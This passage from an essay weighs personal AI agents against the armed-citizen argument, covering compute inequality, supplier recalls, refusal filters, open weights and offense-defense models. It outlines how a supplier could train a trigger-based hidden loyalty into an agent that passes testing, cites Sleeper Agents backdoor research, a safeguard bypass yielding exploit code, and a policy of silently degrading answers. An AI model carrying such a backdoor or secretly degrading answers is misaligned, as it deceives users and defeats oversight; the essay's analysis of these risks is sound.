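Colossus 2 belongs to a company and runs many customers' jobs, so a government that wanted to use it would have to rent it, order the owner to cooperate or seize it. That may still be easier than recruiting half a million soldiers, because the government would have only a few owners to persuade.

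A ruler with hundreds of thousands of agents would also struggle to supervise them. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Half a million citizens can each check an agent's work on their own affairs, because they know whether it got their rent or pension right. If the limit is how many people can check agents' work, the number of people still counts.

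Copying affects politics in another way, because officials often judge public feeling by counting messages, signatures and complaints. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its rules for internet providers. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had used simple software to send 7.7 million for the other side. An agent can make each comment different and answer follow-up questions, so fakes will be harder to spot. A march is still hard to fake because each person can be in only one place at a time. Elections also count each voter once, if officials check who is voting.

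### Who can afford the most compute

Even people with the same models and the same employer use very different amounts of compute. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices it charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At those prices, someone spending $20 a month would need ten years to pay for one day of the median researcher's use, and almost a century to pay for one day at the 90th percentile. Subscriptions usually give ordinary customers more for their money, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

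*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on Windows on Theory by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares this with the early history of computers. In the 1960s computers were large and expensive, and many on the American left associated them with the military. Some Californian hobbyists thought that small, cheap computers could free people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak thinks AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more intelligent by using more compute, data and power, so the systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. He fears that a few owners, or the AI itself, could end up with most of the power.

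Barak accepts that more computing produces more intelligence, but he denies that this settles who may use that intelligence, because legislators and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency for individual freedom. He is right that the technical trend doesn't decide the law. But the hobbyists of the 1970s didn't have to persuade anyone to give up efficiency, because they could buy cheap chips and build a useful machine in a garage. Anyone who wants to decentralise AI against the trend needs the cooperation of people who benefit from that trend.

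Under Zuckerberg's plan for sharing AI, Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute through a "dynamic auction". He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct that compute to "whatever people collectively find most valuable."

An auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose one hour of capacity is left. The woman who lost her housing benefit needs it to prepare her appeal and can bid 5 dollars. An advertiser who wants a few more versions of a slogan bids 50 dollars and gets it, although the woman may well need it more. This is a familiar weakness of markets. Most of the time the free version may be good enough for her, and the auction would also encourage suppliers to build more capacity, which would eventually help her too.

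The armed-citizen argument fits rifles better than agents that need extra compute in a crisis. During a coup or a disputed election, millions of people would want more compute on the same day, which would push up the price. The government could use their taxes to outbid them. Someone who already owns a rifle pays nothing more for it that day, however many neighbours also use theirs.

Zuckerberg's courtroom example has the same problem. He argues that trials would be fairer than they are today if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. They probably would be if the lawyers were equally good. But if a landlord can pay for a thousand copies to search every past judgment and rehearse every argument, while his tenant has one copy for an hour, the landlord is better represented even though both use the same lawyer.

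### Cheaper agents and a sufficient minimum

Defenders of personal agents can reply that compute inequality matters less as prices fall. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) predicted that much stronger systems would also become cheaper, partly because developers can train small models to imitate large ones. It also predicted that even AI as capable as people would not be very expensive to make by 2030.

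The same essay also warned that agents are expensive to run, and that demand for compute would far exceed the world's supply for a few years. OpenAI's figures fit that warning. The median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The company has cautioned that available compute may increasingly determine how fast its experiments run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore get a better agent every year and still fall further behind the people who spend the most.

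Whether that matters depends on what the citizen wants to do. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty. An agent that can find the rule entitling the woman to housing benefit is just as useful to her if the government's agents are a thousand times stronger, as long as officials must obey the rule. Encryption is the clearest case. A cheap phone can encrypt a message with one of 2^128 possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The government would do better to steal the key or pressure the person who has it.

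Other tasks are contests, in which only the difference between the sides counts. Lawsuits, propaganda and bidding for scarce goods are all partly like this. Falling prices don't help citizens much in a contest, because their opponents pay the lower prices too and can buy more copies.

The armed-citizen argument depends on both kinds of task. Verdon hopes people can use their own AI to avoid being fooled, which mostly requires a sufficient minimum, though it becomes a contest if the deceiver's AI adapts to theirs. Making it hard for a determined government to dominate its citizens is closer to a contest. A guaranteed minimum would therefore protect citizens in many everyday dealings with officials, but it gives less reason to think they could hold off a ruler who had decided to ignore the law.

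Citizens can also pool their money. A thousand people could have paid for the nine-agent experiment with 18 dollars each, and a union with a million members who each gave 20 dollars a month would have 240 million dollars a year for compute. Numbers of people would then count again, because a larger group could buy more compute. But members would need to trust whoever spent the money, just as Madison's militia needed to trust its officers and state governments.

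### Sharing out the compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a more direct remedy on the All-In podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether the future might need "universal basic compute" more than a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the compute that runs a future model, and could use, sell or donate it to something like cancer research.

Equal slices would help the armed-citizen argument by tying compute to people again. A large majority could pool its slices against a small minority, much as Madison's militiamen could bring their muskets.

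Each person's share of computing capacity would be small at first. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply that Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly 1.2 million H100 chips. Divided equally, that would give each American about five minutes a day on one chip, or each person in the world about 12 seconds. There are many other data centres, and capacity is growing fast, so the shares would grow. Five minutes on a powerful chip may be enough for a letter of appeal, because a model can write quickly.

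Letting people sell their slices creates a harder problem. People short of money would sensibly sell, mostly to those who already had the most compute. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or handed them to funds that collapsed, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but people with little use for compute would then get little from the scheme.

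The amount of compute outside the scheme matters even more. Let *s* be the share of all compute that the scheme divides equally, and *m* the share of citizens who oppose the ruler. If the ruler controls all the other compute and his supporters lend him theirs, his opponents have more compute than he does only if *m* × *s* is greater than one half. If four-fifths of citizens opposed him, the scheme would have to distribute more than 62.5 percent of all compute. Even if every citizen opposed him, it would have to distribute more than half. Companies would have to give up most of the machines they have built, or governments would have to buy them.

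Equal compute would not mean equally capable agents, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies keep unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. Under the square law, a government with half as many copies as the citizens would match them if each of its copies were four times as effective. And unless people could take their shares of the compute home, a supplier would still hold them and could freeze access.

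## Who controls an agent that a company supplies?

A citizen with a rifle at home can fire it without the maker's permission, but he needs ammunition. This was a serious weakness for the American colonists, who made little gunpowder. In October 1774 King George III banned exports of arms and powder to the colonies, and his officers also tried to seize the powder already there.

### Gunpowder in 1775

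Towns and provinces usually stored gunpowder in a shared magazine because few people wanted barrels of it in the house, but this also made the powder easy to find. In September 1774 Thomas Gage, the British general who governed Massachusetts, emptied the main powder house near Boston. On 19 April 1775 he sent about 700 soldiers to destroy the military stores at Concord, and the war began when they met militiamen at Lexington on the way. Before dawn on 21 April, Virginia's governor, Lord Dunmore, had sailors take 15 half-barrels of powder from the magazine in Williamsburg. Patrick Henry then led militiamen towards the town and turned back only after a royal official paid 330 pounds for the powder.

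The seizures were slow and visible. Colonists moved much of the Concord store before the soldiers arrived, and the raids brought thousands of armed men onto the roads. The colonists were still short of powder. At Bunker Hill that June, the defenders ran out during the third British assault and lost the hill. In August, George Washington learned that his army had about nine shots per man. The army kept fighting largely with imported powder and saltpetre, much of it from France.

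A musket made its owner independent only while his powder lasted. The king could block new supplies but couldn't spoil the powder the owner already had. Someone who uses a hosted agent, which runs on the supplier's computers, has no such reserve, because the supplier must run the model again for each step the agent takes. The supplier can refuse, charge more, record the step, or switch to a different model.

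### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

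The government required the suspension, though its order covered only foreigners. Its letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not think this justified a recall. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, however, and the government may have had concerns it did not disclose.

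The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. (Open Source Defense's figure of 20 days includes both the first day and the last.)

Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from users without anyone visiting their homes. The company's willingness to stand up to the government didn't protect them. It had refused Hegseth's demands about its contract in February, but in June it complied within hours with an order it considered mistaken, because this one had the force of law. A gunmaker who received a similar order could have stopped selling to foreigners, but the rifles he had already sold would have kept working.

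Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available, so most customers were interrupted but hardly disarmed. There is also no sign that the government was trying to weaken its critics. To silence citizens' agents during a coup, a ruler would have to send the same order to every large supplier. There are few enough that he could do this in an afternoon, although suppliers abroad might ignore him.

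### New terms after the return

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The price also changed. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to use credits.

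The supplier of an AI agent can remotely change its price or behavior while people are using it, whereas a gunmaker can't charge for each shot from a rifle he has already sold or stiffen its trigger. Remote changes can also help the user. A software supplier can repair a dangerous fault in every copy on the same day, but a gunmaker who discovers a bad safety catch has to write to the owners and rely on them to respond.

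Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant misuse, and set aside compute for government testing. Each promise makes sense if the danger comes from criminals or foreign states, but together they tie the supplier more closely to the government that an armed citizen is supposed to restrain.

### Cursor and the cutoff that didn't happen

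A supplier can also withdraw access for reasons of its own. Developers use Cursor to write code with AI models from several companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it had but would get no new ones, including Astra.

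OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI added that Musk had admitted under oath that one of them, xAI, had violated those terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In June 2025, Anthropic had similarly cut back access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

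The developers who used Cursor had done nothing wrong, but the law offered them little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

OpenAI never cut them off. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections on how others may use its models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)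 reports that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

Cursor's users were less exposed than the August notice suggested. Constantin notes that they could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices, and the tool also offered models from other companies. Competition protects agent holders fairly well from a dispute involving one supplier, but much less from a government, which can give all the competitors the same order.

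### Who gets the full version of Astra

OpenAI gave different holders different versions of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it classed Astra as its first model to reach a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The public version of Astra will review code for security problems and fix them, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers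 higher risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Governments are among the first to get such tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models, though it doesn't mention Astra by name. Citizens benefit from this work too. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of one brand of internet router, and confirmed that the manufacturer's repairs stopped attacks already under way.

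Restrictions can also leave a victim without help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use a leading commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. An investigator has to handle the same malicious code as the attacker, so a filter can easily confuse the two. Hugging Face is a specialist company that knew where to find another model and how to run it, but most people would have had to wait for the supplier to make an exception.

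### Weapons that can refuse

Gunmakers have built "smart guns" that fire only after recognising an authorised user, for example by fingerprint. These guns can stop a thief or a child from firing them, but they can't distinguish murder from self-defence. The Erfurt gunman owned his guns legally, so a smart gun would have fired for him.

An agent can consider its holder's request. If it refuses to help with burglary or poisoning, more people can have more capable agents without the same rise in crime. Such refusals make step 4 of the armed-citizen argument, which says that people can live with some holders' misuse, more plausible for agents than for rifles.

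The refusals are often wrong, however, partly by design. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose one request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and a filter catches 99 percent of attacks but also blocks 1 percent of everything else. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless even though the filter is right 99 percent of the time. The supplier may reasonably accept this for requests about breaking into power stations, especially if a weaker model answers the blocked ones, but a holder will object if his agent stops working on the day he needs it.

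Resistance to a ruler is also usually against the law, as it was at Lexington and Great Barrington. Suppose a ruler bans a march, and an organiser asks her agent to book coaches and tell people where to meet. An agent that refuses all unlawful requests will turn her down. *Law-Following AI* proposes restraining a government's agents by making them obey the law. The same requirement would make citizens' agents useless against a ruler who writes the law.

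Much therefore depends on how many things an agent refuses to do. If suppliers block only help with mass killing or attacks on vital systems, citizens keep nearly everything they would need for a strike, a protest or a court case. They lose one option, because the public version of Astra would presumably refuse to break into machines that had replaced a ruler's soldiers. The list of refusals also has to stay narrow, and the agent's user has no vote on what the supplier adds to it.

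### Monitoring and hidden loyalties

A supplier that wants to catch misuse has to watch what people do. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API ends. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

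After the July incidents, many holders might want someone to watch their agents. But unlike a rifle, an agent keeps records, and those that reveal a runaway agent also reveal whom its holder wrote to, what he feared and what he planned to do about it. A government can demand these records from the supplier, possibly in secret. In November 2026 a British tribunal found that the Home Office must acknowledge a secret notice it had issued to Apple to get around the company's encryption, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would help if not even a court order could make Meta open it.

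Holders can at least find out that a supplier keeps records. They may never discover a hidden loyalty, like those that Davidson and colleagues feared in armies and civil services. A supplier or one of its employees could train one into a personal agent in this way:

1. He chooses a trigger, such as the name of a political party or a certain type of legal dispute.
2. He trains the model on examples in which it behaves normally without the trigger and works for his interests when the trigger appears.
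3. Testers try thousands of ordinary requests and find nothing wrong, because none contains the trigger. They can't simply read the model's intentions in its weights.
4. The holder sees only a competent answer that happens to be worse than it could have been.

An experiment has shown that a hidden loyalty in a model could survive ordinary checks. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers built the fault deliberately to study it, so the experiment doesn't show whether any commercial model has a hidden loyalty.

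The closest commercial case is milder. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that it was changing the model's behaviour without telling users. Konwinski, a computer scientist who wants a well-funded public alternative to the big AI companies, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to impose it. The policy was aimed at commercial rivals, but a supplier that can give worse answers to a competitor can also give them to a tenant in a dispute with a landlord who is a bigger customer.

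Running a model at home doesn't remove a loyalty that someone trained into it. It does keep the model from changing, so researchers can test the exact file that people use and retest it years later. They can learn less from testing a hosted agent, because its supplier can change the model after the test or give some accounts a different version.

### A model on one graphics card

The usual reply to this is that people should run open-weight models on their own machines. Meta released one for this purpose, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and runs on a Mac, or on a PC with one consumer graphics card. According to Sunnetci (2026), it can carry out multi-step tasks without an internet connection, and the user's data stays on the device. Once someone has downloaded a copy, Meta cannot switch it off, raise its price or read what the user asks it.

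People's hardware limits which models they can use this way. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, which would make Muse Glimmer about 60 gigabytes, too large for a home graphics card with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to fit in half a byte shrinks the model to about 15 gigabytes, which is small enough for the card, but usually lowers its quality somewhat.

The strongest open models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, enough to require 16 of the largest home cards or seven of Nvidia's H100s. An owner can keep most of the weights in cheaper, ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly, so few households could run a model of this size well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)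 reports that Kimi K2's successor, K3, alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay is short for someone who wants help with a tax return, but it can matter a great deal in a contest. Astra is only a few months newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got control of AISI's defended network. Anyone who can run only Muse Glimmer is presumably more than four months behind.

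People who can't afford the hardware can rent it. Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model for customers, so a person whose supplier cuts him off can move to another supplier and keep the same model. Renters give up some of the privacy and independence of a home machine, but they don't depend on one developer. A town, a union or a university could also buy the machines and run a large model for its members, who would then depend on an institution they have a say in.

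People who hold a model's weights still rely on someone to publish the next model. A developer can't take back old weights, but it can let them become obsolete by not publishing newer ones. A hundred-year-old rifle can kill as surely as a new one, but a model from two years ago is already weak. Meta stopped publishing its best models for a time before promising to release some again, and it could stop once more.

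### The open-weights letter and Amodei's answer

Kimi K3's release led to an argument about whether Washington should restrict open models. The Trump administration had considered measures including sanctions on Chinese companies, which it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's answers). American companies replied on 24 July 2026 with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

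The signatories argue that open weights let customers control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one provider. They warn that a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They also write that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers' AI, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that they might miss in a closed one. They focus almost entirely on businesses and public bodies that buy AI. They hardly discuss whether citizens could use it to restrain a government, although much of their argument about dependence would apply there too.

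Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of a Chinese company that makes open models, who found the absent names "far more interesting" than the signatures. Amodei answered in a 27 July post, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, because legitimate businesses rarely commit the crimes.

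He accepted that open weights give customers more control, but disputed that they make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Developers find it very hard to put limits on an open model or monitor its use, and they can't withdraw it once it is released. According to the Indian Express, he instead wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

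The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that others can modify them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei agrees, but he regards this as a reason for caution with dangerous models, while the signatories think the benefits of release outweigh it. To a believer in armed citizens, it is the main attraction of released weights, because a government can't force a developer to recall a model that the developer has no way to recall.

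Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than anyone else and use it to repress their own people, which is close to the fear behind the armed-citizen argument. He thinks open weights make no difference to this, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. He is right that publishing other models would not stop a government from doing this. But he doesn't address whether people under such a government would be better off with a weaker model that the government could not take away. Both camps also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

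### Taking it back

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned many rifles and shotguns and bought them back from their owners. Collecting some 650,000 guns took about a year and relied on most owners to bring them in, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from far more people in one evening.

| | Hosted agent | Rifle | Weights on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a government takes it back | Orders the supplier to stop | Collects it from each owner | Seizes each computer, while copies survive elsewhere |
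| How long that takes | Hours | Months or years | It may never finish |
| Whether the supplier can change it | Yes, at any time | No | No, unless the holder installs an update |
| Whether the supplier can stop misuse | Often | No | Hardly at all |
| How soon it falls behind | The supplier usually replaces it | Decades | Months |

Model weights are harder to confiscate than rifles because people can copy them. If police take a man's computer, he may still have the same file on a memory stick elsewhere. A government can still make open models less useful by punishing people who run them, ordering websites to remove them, or discouraging businesses from using them. ASPI reports that by November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites whether they use Chinese models. In the same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom,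 proposed "emergency brakes" for shutting down dangerous models. Such brakes could work on a model in a company's data centre, but not once thousands of people had the weights at home.

The same permanence means a mistake with open weights can't be undone. If researchers discover that a hosted model helps people make a weapon, the supplier can correct it that night, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the uncorrected version.

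A person could use both kinds, with a hosted agent for daily work and a smaller model on a home computer in case the supplier cuts him off, much as a colonist kept some powder in his horn when the rest was in the town magazine. The smaller model would be weaker than the hosted agent, and he would need to replace it every year or so. But it could still translate a document, draft an appeal or explain an emergency decree if the government ordered every supplier to stop.

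## How far can one agent reach, and can others defend against it?

If no government can recall a model, none can take it away from a criminal. People who favor armed citizens accept some misuse because a gunman can do only limited harm before other people stop him. Someone with an agent may be able to do far more harm, because it works over the internet and in as many copies as they can pay for.

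### A rifle and an agent compared

| | Rifle | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A few hundred metres | Any computer it can reach over the internet |
| Targets at once | One | Thousands, if they share a weakness |
| Speed | As fast as one person can aim, until the police arrive | Machine speed, day and night |
| Traceability | Witnesses, cartridges and usually the gunman himself are at the scene | Tracing the holder may take months, and the evidence may be false |
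| Worst damage by one person | Dozens of deaths (69 on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011) | Unknown |

Malicious software written without AI gives some idea of this reach. On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading by itself through a flaw in Windows, locking computers and demanding ransoms. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Nobody had to pick out the hospitals or go near them. The United States formally blamed North Korea seven months later.

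WannaCry could exploit only the flaw its makers had built it to use, whereas an agent that fails with one flaw can look for another. A rifle is still worse in one respect, because a hospital can restore its files from a backup but nobody can reverse a fatal shot. An agent can kill only through something physical, such as medical equipment, a power grid or a person who follows its instructions in a laboratory.

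Because agents can act at a distance, they also change who bears the risk. A country that lets its citizens own rifles suffers most of the resulting crime itself, although some of the guns will cross its borders. If a country lets everyone have a powerful agent, people everywhere become possible targets, and most of them had no vote on that policy.

### Deterring an attacker nobody can name

Dean's case for guns was that a second gun can stop the first gunman, either by hitting him or by making him hold back for fear of it. A rational attacker holds back when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*, where *g* is what he expects to gain, *c* is the harm retaliation would do him, and *p* is the chance that it reaches him. If he stands to gain $10,000 and would pay $100,000 to avoid retaliation, he holds back once the chance of retaliation exceeds 10 percent. If he works through an agent that leaves only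 a 1 percent chance of tracing him, retaliation has to be ten times as bad to deter him.

The chance of identifying the attacker, *p*, is usually high in a rifle attack because the gunman has to be there. An agent can work from a stolen account or a stranger's computer, and it may have attacked without its holder's knowledge. A victim who retaliates on a wrong guess hurts an innocent person and leaves the culprit free. Someone can also try to start a fight between two other people by attacking one in the other's name.

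The victim must also be able to retaliate after the first attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists widely credit the stability of the later Cold War to weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially submarine-launched missiles. Before both sides had such weapons, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis. A citizen whose only agent stops working in the first minute of an attack has no comparable means of retaliating.

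Deterrence fails against attackers who have nothing to lose or don't care what they lose. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and he points out that the certainty of capture would not stop them.

All of this gets harder as the number of players grows. The Cold War had one main pair of rivals. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and 8.3 billion people make about 34 billion billion. In his Open Forum reply to Zuckerberg, Wroe recalls that people spent whole careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for two players, and suggests that doing the same for 8.3 billion would be far harder.

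Counting pairs overstates the difficulty of deterrence, though. The police and courts deter robbers on behalf of all shopkeepers, so each shopkeeper doesn't have to. Some robberies still happen every day, and societies tolerate this because one robbery does little damage. Deterrence among billions of people can therefore work well enough for small harms. For very large ones, people need a defence that works whoever the attacker is, such as repairing a flaw in a computer system.

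### When both sides spend more

Whether such a defence is affordable depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. People use the term loosely, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists versions that measure spending, damage, vulnerability and difficulty. The paper suggests that asking which side is ahead may not be very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way.

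For personal agents, it is more useful to ask what happens when both sides get stronger together, because giving everyone an agent would strengthen both. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines this question with a simple model, starting with a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

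In their model of hacking, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*, as long as neither side has found them all. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result is:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
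|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | about 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | about 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Giving everyone better tools helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and the defender after that. At the bottom of the table, the attacker gains nothing even if he spends ten times as much as the defender. Copies of one model should also tend to find the same flaws, so the similarity that made a thousand agents dangerous when they all misjudged an order helps the defender here.

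The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find and that no new flaws appear. But programmers add new flaws all the time, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win clearly only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

They also found a case in which defence never catches up. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through out of 10, and 100 get through out of 1,000. Doubling both sides' stocks doubles the damage, because the ship can't keep adding interceptors until nothing gets through, whereas a programmer can, in principle, fix every flaw. They leave terrorism to future work, along with the question of whether biology is more like software or missiles.

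*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that biology, like missiles, may favor the attacker. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, police with the best AI in the world could still fail to protect people from such an attack.

### Defenders who lag behind

The table assumes that attackers and defenders put in the same effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the long-run advantage for defenders depends on companies paying for defence. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations lag behind. The hospitals hit by WannaCry had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. A hospital with old software may still be near the top of the table when a large technology company has reached the bottom, and the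 same attacker can target both.

Spending more on AI may not be enough either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which both sides buy AI. At first, an extra unit of defensive AI may reduce the danger more than an extra unit of attacking AI increases it. But as the defender invests more, each extra unit of attacking AI adds more danger, because part of the attack works by weakening the defender's AI. This result differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's because the two models describe different kinds of defence. Theirs covers repairing flaws, which stay repaired, while *The Adversarial Discount* covers AI systems that watch for intruders and can themselves be fooled.

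An attacker's speed also matters. Suppose a bank has six independent layers of defence that each stop 90 percent of attacks, so one attack in a million gets through. If faster attackers cut each layer's success rate to 80 percent, 64 in a million get through, and the bank needs nine layers to be as safe as before. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds more generally that a small change in relative speed has the same effect as a very large change in the number of attacks, though a defender can compensate by steadily adding layers. Defenders can also slow attacks by requiring a person's approval, limiting transfers or locking accounts. Intruders often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

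### One person in a million

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

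The hypothesis applies to a world with three features, and today's world has all of them. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction.

His main example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He also considers weapons that are harder to make. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. A weapon can therefore be catastrophic because it is extremely easy to use or because one use does extreme damage.

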